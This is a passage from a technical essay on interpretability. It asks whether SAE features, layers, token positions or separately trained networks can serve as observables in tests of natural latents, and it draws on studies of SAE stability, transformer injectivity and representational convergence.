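They then tested five types of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. On the manifold for years, many features tracked the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes one feature on the temperature manifold that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat. Dilution should help redundancy a little, since several features cover each region, but no single feature covers the whole range.

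Bhalla and colleagues also came close to using features as observables. They recorded which features were active together and fitted a pairwise model, which estimates how strongly each pair is linked after accounting for the other features. Clusters of linked features matched known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity between the features' directions was a poor guide to these clusters.

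This is encouraging evidence that dependence among features can point to a larger concept, but it doesn't test mediation. In a shattered manifold, the features are negatively dependent, because when one region's feature is active, the others are not. As with the branches of mathematics, conditioning on a broad label such as "this is a month" could then make the features more dependent. The mediating latent is the exact position on the manifold.

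The type of SAE also matters. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type works well only if concepts have a particular geometry. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK SAE separates concepts by angle, and because it always uses k features, it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

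Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored features with F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. They also designed a new type of autoencoder, SpaDE, that did well on both kinds of cluster. But they designed it on the assumption that concepts are separated by distance, and they don't claim it is best in general.

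An experimenter who uses SAE features as observables assumes something about the geometry of concepts. This is awkward in a test of natural abstraction, which is meant to identify the concepts a network has. A concept that doesn't fit the assumed geometry may fail the test because the SAE had already split it up.

### Features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that asking whether a dictionary's features make sense to people isn't enough to check it. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each SAE. They scored each description by how well a model could use it to tell correctly highlighted tokens from wrongly highlighted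 ones.

In many settings, features from the randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a control that replaced the input embeddings with noise, the scores were close to chance. This is probably because text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network preserves. However, Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained networks became more varied in later layers. They claim only that high average scores don't prove that SAEs have learned anything from training.

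Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. The best single feature predicted a known concept with an accuracy of 0.69 in the restricted SAEs and 0.72 in the normal ones.

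The second of these results is discouraging even for the normal SAEs. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally common, a 28% error rate can leave up to 0.86 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the best feature for a concept may carry little information about it.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on synthetic data built from 3,200 known directions. With realistic differences in how often the directions appeared, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The data were sums of sparse, independent concepts, as the theoretical defence of sparse coding assumes. However, that defence covers ideal sparse coding, and actual SAEs can fall well short of it. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

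Reproducibility is a better check than interpretability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many of the features still had convincing descriptions. Checking reproducibility requires SAEs trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to an earlier finding that features match well between adjacent layers.

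### Can a better SAE fix this?

Defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply that the features that reappear across seeds account for most of the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequently active features tended to be shared, although many of the unmatched features were fairly active too. They and Leask and colleagues also think SAEs can be useful without being unique. For example, a feature can help someone find a bug even if it doesn't appear in every dictionary.

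Researchers are also making dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE and had far fewer unstable features. But the method requires training several SAEs first, and further training made some features less stable again.

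Stability can also be easy to achieve at the expense of accuracy. In the same study, a ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. Measured stability also depends on how researchers count matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement between seeds. The strictest requires the encoder and decoder weights to give the same match, while the others use only the decoder.

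A perfectly stable dictionary would give Alice and Bob the same observables. They could get the same benefit today by downloading the same public dictionary, and the translation theorem would then apply to latents over its features. But that agreement would be a convention and wouldn't make the features redundant, because there is little reason for an SAE, stable or not, to store a concept in many places.

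### Features as candidate latents

All of these problems arise from using features as the observables X_1, X_2 and so on. A feature is already a summary of many activations, so it seems better suited to the role of Λ. The experimenter would choose other variables as the observables and test whether the feature satisfies the two conditions over them. This fits the workflow Wentworth suggested for Llama.

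If the observables are two groups of 500 neurons in the 1,000-neuron layer, a feature for the concept C would do well on redundancy, since either group reveals C to within 0.05 bits. Storing C in only one feature is no longer a problem, because the test doesn't require the other features to carry information about it. Splitting also does less harm, because "algebra" and "mathematics" can both be candidates and be compared over the same observables.

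Mediation is still hard to satisfy with a single feature, as it was with one concept among 20, so a set of features, or even the SAE's complete list of activations, is a more plausible candidate. The complete list might still fail because it omits whatever the SAE couldn't reconstruct, and the groups may also share some of that missing information.

Seed dependence also becomes easier to interpret. Suppose Alice and Bob train SAEs from different seeds but use the same two groups of neurons as observables. If one of Alice's features is redundant over the groups and Bob's complete list of activations mediates between the groups, his list must determine her feature, even if it contains no matching feature. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that subspaces reappear even where individual features don't. That finding isn't strong evidence for natural latents, though, because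 any SAE that reconstructs the layer well will preserve most of the information in Alice's features, whether or not they are redundant.

Among tens of thousands of features, some will also score well on redundancy by luck or because they are almost never active. The experimenter should therefore run the same search on features from a randomised network and count how many pass. Since the features no longer serve as the observables, the experimenter still has to choose observables. Groups of neurons are one option. Layers and token positions are others, since a transformer's design already divides its activations that way.

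## Can layers or token positions serve as observables?

Layers and token positions, like neurons, are part of a network's design, so any two experimenters can easily use the same ones. They also come in a fixed order, unlike the neurons within a layer.

The network computes each layer from the one before it, and in most language models each position receives information from all the earlier positions. Layers and positions are therefore not separate in the way that distant chunks of gas are, and their connections can determine a test's result regardless of what the network has learned.

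### Two layers always pass

Let L_1 be the full state of one layer, meaning all its activations at every position, and let L_2 be the full state of a later layer. If the network has no internal randomness, L_2 = f(L_1) for some function f.

Now let the latent be L_2 itself. Both observables determine it, so there is no redundancy error. Once we know L_2, the second observable can't vary, so it can't depend on the first. There is therefore no mediation error either, and L_2 is an exact natural latent.

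This is true of any two layers in any such network. Exact natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so L_2 is also unique apart from how it is encoded. A network with random weights would get the same perfect score, as would one whose second layer recorded only whether the first pixel's value was even.

The concepts people care about usually fail. Suppose L_2 reveals whether a text is in French. The redundancy error of "French" is zero, but its mediation error is

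I(L_1; L_2 | French) = H(L_2 | French)

which is everything else that the second layer contains. "French" could pass only if the network had thrown away the rest of the text by then.

### Three layers pass only if nothing is lost

With a third layer, L_3 = g(L_2), the result is no longer automatic. If Λ is an exact natural latent over all three layers, mediation requires L_2 and L_3 to be independent given Λ. Since L_2 determines L_3, this is possible only if L_3 is constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines L_3. By the same argument applied to L_1 and L_2, Λ also determines L_2.

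Redundancy requires L_3 to determine Λ, and Λ determines L_2, so L_3 determines L_2. The third layer has therefore lost no information that the second contained. With n layers, an exact natural latent exists only if the last layer still determines the second. The first layer can contain extra information, because no later layer depends on that information.

If information does disappear along the way, the last layer still has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is

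H(L_2|L_n) + ... + H(L_(n−1)|L_n)

For example, suppose the first of four layers holds a random whole number from 0 to 15, and each later layer halves the previous layer's number and rounds down. The layers then hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits. The table gives the errors in bits when each layer's state is used as the latent.

| Latent | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
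| Layer 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

No latent passes the strong test. The second layer passes the weak test exactly, but it would do so in any network, because it can always be computed from the first layer.

### What survives a long chain

Wentworth's essay *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the party game in which people whisper a message along a line, examines how much information a long chain can lose. Let M_0 be the original message and M_n the message after n whispers. The mutual information between M_0 and M_n can't rise as n grows, because nobody hears the original again, and it can't fall below zero. It therefore approaches a limit, and near that limit each whisper loses almost nothing. In the long run, information about the original is either lost or almost perfectly conserved.

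The essay also shows what perfect conservation requires. Some function of each message must equal some function of the next:

f_n(M_n) = f_(n+1)(M_(n+1))

If the players in a game of Telephone always pass on the right number of words, the message keeps its length even when the words change. An exact natural latent over two observables requires the same kind of constraint. This is why Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* describes information that travels far as being redundant over many times or places.

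Information can also survive when every step is noisy. In the essay's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first one, throws the first away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a small independent error. After 25 rounds, the typical error of a single piece is five times that of one cut. But the rounds add errors to the average length with variances of only 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, relative to one cut, and these never total more than 1. The average therefore remains about as good as one noisy measurement of the original string.

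In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner proved a formal version of the theorem for any Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable depends on the past only through the variable just before it. A commenter on the original essay found the mathematics close to a tautology, since part of it amounts to saying that you can't keep losing information forever.

That criticism partly applies to neural networks. Their layers form a Markov chain that starts with the input, but the theorem puts no limit on how many layers it takes for the losses to stop. A network with 40 layers and 200 bits of input could lose 5 bits at every layer and have none left at the end. Networks also lack the chaotic collisions that wipe out most information in a gas. A network without randomness can lose information only by mapping different inputs to the same state.

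### What a layer test can still measure

An experimenter can choose a latent Λ in advance and estimate H(Λ|L_i) at each depth. The true value can't fall from one layer to the next, since later layers depend on the input only through earlier ones. If a probe's estimate falls with depth, the network must have made Λ easier to read without adding any information about it. If the estimate rises, the network may have discarded information about Λ or just made it harder to read.

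For example, this would show where an image classifier stops representing the background of a photograph. The measurement would be useful, but it uses only the redundancy condition and needs a latent from another source.

Another option is to take a group of neurons from each layer. One group needn't determine the next, so the test's result isn't guaranteed. But the experimenter again has to choose the groups, and the residual stream may give them a lot in common just by carrying its content forward.

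### Token positions and de Finetti's theorem

Token positions look more promising, because they resemble the separate regions of space or time in the theory's examples. A reader can often recognise a document's language or topic from any one paragraph.

There is also a theorem that guarantees a mediator for some sequences. A sequence is exchangeable if shuffling it doesn't change its probability. According to de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a hidden value θ and then drew every item independently from the same distribution, which depends only on θ:

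p(x_1, ..., x_n) = ∫ p(θ) p(x_1|θ) ... p(x_n|θ) dθ

So θ is an exact mediator. For coin flips, it is the bias of the coin.

The sequence must be infinite, or part of one that could go on forever. Schwarz states the theorem for an endless series of coin flips in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* Suppose we draw both balls from an urn that contains one red and one black ball. The draws are exchangeable because their order doesn't matter, but they always differ, while independent draws from the same distribution would sometimes match.

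The theorem also doesn't address redundancy. A single word usually reveals little about θ, just as a single flip reveals little about a coin's bias. The essay *calculating natural latents via resampling* tests a system of 24 normally distributed observables with a known latent. The latent mediates almost perfectly and misses weak redundancy by only 0.03 bits, but it misses strong redundancy by 2.14 bits. The usual remedy is to merge observables into blocks, which for text suggests using whole passages instead of single tokens.

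### Topics in language models

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, applied the theorem to language models. With exchangeable data, the best prediction of the next item is an average over the possible values of θ, weighted by how probable each one is given the items so far:

p(x_(n+1) | x_1, ..., x_n) = ∫ p(x_(n+1)|θ) p(θ|x_1, ..., x_n) dθ

A perfect predictor therefore behaves as if it had inferred θ. Word order matters in real text, but a document's mix of topics hardly depends on it, so Zhang and colleagues expected language models to represent that mix.

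They trained a small transformer on 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each, with every word drawn independently from a mix of five topics. They then trained a linear probe on the transformer's activations to identify each document's main topic. The probe was correct 83% of the time in the easiest setting and 71% in the hardest, compared with 87% and 80% for a statistical topic model designed for this kind of data.

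The probe might have computed the topics itself from the individual words. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers, each on data from a different set of topics. Each transformer's activations gave good predictions only for the topics it was trained on, so the transformers had learned something about those topics.

For real text, the targets were 20 topics that the statistical model had found. On Wikipedia articles, a probe on GPT-2 identified the main topic 86.7% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A probe on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights was right 58.1% of the time. Training therefore helps, but a probe can recover a good deal about the topic even from an untrained network. Probes on earlier and later layers of the trained models were about equally accurate.

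In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) extended this work to other hidden variables. They argued that a good predictor's state should contain a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary that predicts the next item as well as the whole sequence does. If the items come from a bell curve of unknown centre and width, the average and spread of the items so far are enough. Their probes recovered these quantities from a small transformer, even on sequences unlike those in training.

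Large language models don't fit this picture exactly. On exchangeable data, a Bayesian reasoner's prediction shouldn't shift in any predictable direction as more items arrive, which is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate this property and concluded that their learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

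These experiments test what can be learned about θ from a network's state, which is relevant to redundancy. They don't test whether θ mediates between positions, and de Finetti's theorem doesn't guarantee that it does. Under the theorem, the words are independent given θ, but the activations at a later position contain information about many words. Suppose each word has 8 bits of uncertainty given θ. If the states at positions 10 and 30 both determine the first ten words, they share 80 bits that θ doesn't account for.

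### A late state can determine the whole prompt

Most language models are causal transformers, in which each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt. One might expect its state to keep only a rough summary of the prompt, since several steps in a transformer can give the same output for different inputs.

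Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, the function from prompts to last-position states is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different states. The theorem assumes random starting weights, a finite vocabulary and maximum prompt length, smooth ("analytic") functions throughout the network, and a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

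The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights. The square of this distance is analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, where random weights have probability zero of falling. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that a training step can distort the space of weights but can't map a region with volume into the zero-volume set.

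They also searched for collisions in six language models, using 100,000 prompts from sources that included Wikipedia and computer code. They compared about 5 billion pairs, and no two prompts gave the same state in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions there either.

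Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. It starts at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state, then moves to the next position. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, in an average of 28 seconds. But SIPIT requires the states at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

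### How far the theorem applies to real models

The result covers real prompts, not arbitrary lists of numbers fed into the network. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly states that typical language models are invertible on the inputs they actually receive, but not on every conceivable input.

Computers also store activations with limited precision. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must produce the same state. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it would need more tokens to reach this limit.

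Even coarse rounding leaves most shorter prompts distinct. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theory to each layer separately and tested Llama and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations. With 4 bits, which allow only 16 values for each activation, he found a small number, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also became harder to separate as the prompts grew longer.

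*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a more pessimistic result, that certain different sequences can have final states that are arbitrarily close together. At the low precision many models use, the model then can't respond to them differently, which leads to mistakes in tasks such as counting and copying. Two prompts can therefore have final states that differ in theory but are indistinguishable in practice. For most short prompts, though, it is reasonable to assume that the final state determines the text.

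### What injectivity does to the tests

Let S_10 and S_30 be the states at positions 10 and 30 of the same text. If S_30 determines the first 30 tokens, it also determines S_10, because the network computes S_10 from the first ten. This is the two-layer problem in reverse. S_10 is then an exact natural latent over the two positions, regardless of the text's subject or the network's weights.

Any property of the first ten tokens, from their topic to whether they contain an odd number of e's, is then perfectly redundant over all positions from 10 onward. Finding that a concept is redundant over token positions would therefore mean very little.

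With three positions, the strong test nearly always fails instead. An exact natural latent over positions 10, 20 and 30 exists only if S_10 determines S_20, which requires the first ten tokens to determine the next ten. If each new token adds 4 bits of uncertainty, using the first ten tokens as the latent gives a mediation error of 40 bits. This result depends on how predictable the text is, not on the network. The weak test always passes with S_20 as the latent, because S_20 can also be recovered from S_30.

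The theorem also affects the test on layers. The full state of any layer determines the last position's final state, so if that final state determines the prompt, every layer's full state does too. An exact natural latent then exists over any number of layers, but it is the entire prompt.

The fact that later token positions have read earlier ones doesn't by itself disqualify them as observables, since distant chunks of gas have also influenced each other. But a gas soon loses nearly all trace of that influence, and the little that remains is worth calling an abstraction. A transformer, however, can keep the whole text, which includes every abstraction and everything else.

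### Running the passages separately

The simplest fix is to run the network separately on two passages, A and B, so that neither can influence the other's activations, and to use the network's final states on them, S_A and S_B, as the observables. Neither state determines the other unless the passages themselves are that closely related, so the observables no longer pass the test automatically.

But if the function from passages to states is injective, S_A contains exactly the same information as A, and S_B contains the same information as B. Reversible encoding doesn't affect either condition, so for every latent

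H(Λ|S_A) = H(Λ|A) and I(S_A; S_B | Λ) = I(A; B | Λ)

The exact test therefore measures the dataset. It gives the same result when the text itself serves as the observables, and a network with random weights gives the same result as a trained one. The network affects the result only if the latent comes from its activations, as in the agent design, or if the experimenter limits how much of each state counts.

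### Noise and simple probes

Adding noise to the states is one way to limit what counts as observable, but the noise has to be fairly large to make any difference. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states in Nikolaou and colleagues' sample of prompts were 0.129 apart. Noise that moves a state by less than half that distance leaves it closer to its original position than to any other prompt's state in the sample.

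Larger noise may also destroy information the network uses. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested whether noise could protect users' prompts from an attacker who tried to pick out the original prompt from a list. None of the 1,536 settings of normally distributed noise hid the prompts moderately well while also preserving the model's predictions moderately well.

The shape of the noise also mattered. In Mistral-7B, noise along carefully chosen directions reduced a simple attacker's success rate to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other noise that damaged the predictions about as much. But an attacker who knew the directions succeeded every time by giving them less weight.

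A natural-latent test doesn't need noise strong enough to protect privacy. Noise that hides the exact wording but preserves the topic might be enough, though Bell didn't test this. Even then, if both positions were in one prompt, the later state would probably reveal many details of the earlier text, so the topic would still fail mediation. The amount of noise would also partly determine which latents survive.

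Another possible limit is to count only what a simple probe can recover. Zhang and colleagues gave a small transformer sequences of random numbers and trained linear probes on its state at the tenth position. The probes recovered the tenth number perfectly, along with the average and spread of all ten, but could not recover the other nine numbers. (The inputs were continuous, so the theorem about finite vocabularies doesn't strictly apply.) Judged by what linear probes can recover, this network does keep a summary and drop the details.

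That makes redundancy over positions a meaningful finding again. If a linear probe can recover the topic at every position but can't recover the number of e's, the network treats the two differently. But a simple probe misses some of the information that two states share, so it makes a latent look like a better mediator than it is. The proof that a mediator determines a redund also relies on true entropies. With a restricted probe, the mediation and redundancy conditions could both appear to hold without guaranteeing that Alice can translate her latent into Bob's.

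### Two passages by the same author

Zhang and colleagues suggested a document's author as one of the next latents to look for, because an author's habits depend little on word order. A small example shows how much the result depends on how the experimenter arranges the passages.

Suppose two authors are equally prolific and two topics are equally common. Each passage reveals its topic and has 15 places where the author chooses between two phrasings, such as "while" and "whilst". One author uses the first phrasing 80% of the time and the other uses it 20% of the time. Seeing one choice leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the author, while seeing all 15 leaves only 0.02 bits. A passage contains about 12.8 bits of information.

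The experimenter records the network's state at the end of each passage. We assume that each state determines all the text the network has processed up to that point. When the two passages differ in author or topic, the latent refers to the first passage. Each table cell gives the mediation error followed by the largest redundancy error, both in bits.

| Arrangement | Author | Topic | Whole first passage |
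| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt, same author, unrelated topics | 11.8, 0.02 | 11.8, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Separate runs, same author, unrelated topics | 0, 0.02 | 0.96, 1 | 0, 11.8 |
| Separate runs, unrelated authors, same topic | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 11.8 |
| Separate runs, same author and topic | 1, 0.02 | 0.96, 0 | 0, 10.8 |

When both passages are in a single prompt, the author is almost perfectly redundant but a very poor mediator, because the second state also contains the whole first passage. The first passage meets both conditions with no error, and would even if the two passages had nothing in common.

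Running the passages separately fixes this. The author is then very nearly an exact natural latent if the topics are unrelated. If the passages also share a topic, the author alone misses mediation by 1 bit, and the natural latent is the author and topic together. Real passages by one author may also share a genre, a period and a publisher, so the author alone would rarely mediate unless the experimenter varied all of these.

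Which latent passes the test also depends on how the experimenter pairs the passages. The author counts as natural if passages are paired by author, and the topic does if they are paired by topic, even though the network and its weights are the same. To learn something about the network, the experimenter could train the same simple probe on the trained model's states and on those of a copy with random weights. If the author were much easier to read from the trained model's states, training would have made a difference, as it did for topics in GPT-2.

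## What is tested when the observables are networks trained from different seeds?

Neurons, layers and token positions belong to a single network, so they can depend on one another just because of how that network computes. Separately trained networks don't have this problem, since none of them receives signals from the others. They also seem to fit the natural abstraction hypothesis better, since it is about many minds arriving at the same concepts. If ten networks trained from different seeds all represent some variable, that variable might seem to be redundant over ten observables.

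Whether networks trained from different seeds count as observables depends on what the experimenter treats as random. Entropy and mutual information describe variables that could have taken other values, and a network can vary in more than one way. The experimenter can fix the trained networks and draw random inputs, or can treat the seeds as random. The networks can also serve as Alice and Bob, the two agents modeling the data, in which case the observables are pieces of data rather than networks.

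### Fixed networks and random inputs

Suppose that two networks have finished training and the experimenter runs both on the same randomly chosen images. The activations A_1 and A_2 then vary only because the image X varies:

A_1 = f_1(X) and A_2 = f_2(X)

This is the system design again, with whole networks as the parts. The entropy of the largest exactly redundant latent is the Gács–Körner common information:

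K(A_1; A_2) = max H(V), where V = g_1(A_1) = g_2(A_2)

In small cases, we can find V with a drawing. We list the possible values of A_1 on the left and those of A_2 on the right, and connect two values if some input produces both. Each connected cluster is one value of V. Suppose the images show cats, dogs, cars and trucks in equal numbers. Network 1 distinguishes cats, dogs and vehicles, while Network 2 distinguishes pets, cars and trucks. "Cat" and "dog" both connect to "pet", and "vehicle" connects to both "car" and "truck", so there are two clusters. V is whether the image shows an animal or a vehicle, and K is 1 bit.

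Since each network determines V, the information they share splits into two parts:

I(A_1; A_2) = K(A_1; A_2) + I(A_1; A_2 | V)

The last term is the mediation error of V, so an exact natural latent exists only when the common information equals the mutual information. In the example, both are 1 bit.

Even rare errors can eliminate common information. If Network 2 mistakes one dog in 1,000 for a truck, "dog" connects to "truck", the two clusters merge, and K drops from 1 bit to 0. The mutual information falls only to 0.997 bits, and "animal or vehicle" has a redundancy error of 0.003 bits. An experimenter would therefore use the approximate conditions.

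Neither version requires V to be meaningful. If every network keeps an image's average brightness, or a watermark in the corner, that detail is redundant over the networks. Language models are a more extreme case, because the final state usually determines a short prompt. The largest latent they share is then the whole prompt, and would be even if all the networks had random weights.

Adding networks makes the test stricter, but another seed may add little if its network keeps the same irrelevant details. Suppose two networks both store an animal's species and the background, which are independent and carry one bit each. The pair is then the exact natural latent. If we add a third network that stores only the species, the background is no longer redundant. But the species alone fails mediation by 1 bit, because the first two networks still share the background.

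### Random seeds

Now suppose that the seeds are random and the trained weights are the observables. Training turns a dataset D and a seed S_i into weights:

W_1 = T(D, S_1) and W_2 = T(D, S_2)

If the dataset is fixed and the experimenter draws the seeds independently, W_1 and W_2 are independent. Their mutual information is zero, so only a constant can be exactly redundant over them.

Networks trained on the same data D can be very alike and still give no information about each other. Suppose that training on D always produces a dog detector, whatever the seed. Finding one in the first network tells us nothing new about the second, since we already knew it would have one. Whether a network contains a dog detector therefore has zero entropy. With fixed data, neither condition can pick out the features that every network has, which are what people usually mean by universal features.

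Networks trained on the same dataset from different seeds are dependent when the dataset is uncertain. The dataset then mediates between them exactly, because the seeds are the only other influence and they are independent. If Λ describes the dataset, a redundancy test measures how much each network reveals about its training data. The information revealed may be a general pattern or a phone number that every network memorised.

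For example, a coin might come up heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with each bias equally likely. A network is trained on 1,000 flips and stores only the number of heads. That number has an entropy of about 7 bits. One bit identifies the coin's bias, and the other 6 reflect chance variation in that particular sample.

The table gives the mediation error followed by the largest redundancy error, both in bits. "Number of heads" refers to the first network's data.

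| Training data | Number of heads | Which coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed set for both networks | Constant | Constant |
| One random set for both networks | 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| A separate random set for each network | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two networks learn from flips of a coin. If both learn from the same flips, the natural latent is the exact number of heads, and most of the information in that count is noise. If each learns from its own flips, the natural latent is the coin's bias, which is the only lasting fact in this example. Changing the seed doesn't affect either result.

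### Two networks as Alice and Bob

The translation theorem does not directly cover either of these designs. It covers the agent design with two networks, in which the observables X_1 and X_2 are pieces of data, such as two patches of an image. The experimenter compares one latent from each network over the same data. The theorem applies if one latent is natural over the patches and the other mediates between them.

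The measurements can look the same as in the random-input design, since the experimenter runs both networks on the same images. But a watermark no longer counts just because both networks keep it. It would also have to be readable from each patch.

An experiment can test whether real networks satisfy the theorem's assumptions, including the assumption that both networks make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2. It can't refute the theorem itself. Networks that differ only in their seeds are good candidates, because they learn from the same data and usually end up with similar predictions. The theorem covers only latents that are natural over the data, so two networks could disagree about most things without contradicting it.

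Wentworth's informal comparison of two image generators is probably the closest thing to such a test so far. Most published evidence on agreement between networks fits the random-input design.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

The most direct study of seeds is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), in which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five language models trained from different seeds with the same architecture and data. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models, which is roughly a rotation of the axes. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the four models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

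About 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium passed (1,253 of 98,304), almost the same share as in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These shares depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is principled. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 small models three-quarters of the way through training and found that 11.3% of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. (They counted matches separately for each pair of models, so their 5.7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%.) Switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than switching off other neurons did.

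Both studies kept the networks fixed and varied only the text. Some of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found respond to the format of the input, as one would expect from that design. Some track a token's position in the text, and 105 respond to the marker that opens every text. Other universal neurons respond to something closer to what people mean by concepts, such as places in Canada or Japan.

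The networks may share a lot of information despite the low percentages. A concept that sits in one neuron in the first network may be spread over many neurons in the second, and a search for single matching neurons would miss it. This doesn't matter if each whole layer is one observable, because rotating the axes within an observable changes neither condition.

Two variables can be highly correlated without being redundant. For example, two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.8 share 0.74 bits of information, but their Gács–Körner common information is zero. So "universal" neurons could still fail a redundancy test, and a layer could pass one even if it contains neurons without a match.

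### Do vision and language models agree?

The best-known evidence for agreement comes from networks that differ in much more than their seeds. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

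The main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. The experimenter gives both networks the same set of items, finds the ten items closest to each item in each network's activations, and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is the fraction of neighbours shared, averaged over all items, and ranges from 0 to 1.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training set. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models had higher similarity scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. They leave open whether the gap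 between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

The comparison of vision models also uses fixed networks and random inputs. The comparison of images with captions is stricter because the two networks receive different inputs. A watermark that appears only in the image can't be redundant over both networks, but anything the image and caption share still can be.

Huh and colleagues also explain mathematically why agreement might arise. They imagine a world of discrete events, in which images and text are different encodings of the same events. Certain learners represent two observations so that the similarity of their vectors matches, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

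PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time. If each has a probability of 1% and they occur together with a probability of 0.5%, the PMI is about 5.6 bits. Suppose that each event has exactly one image and one text, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same in both encodings, so a vision learner and a language learner learn the same similarities.

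In this idealised world, an image and its text each determine the whole event, so the exact natural latent over the two is the entire event. The Platonic hypothesis is about converging on a complete model, while natural abstraction is about converging on particular summaries, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the two kinds of model can agree. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation on more basic grounds. One reason it gives is that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

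### Recalibrating the scores

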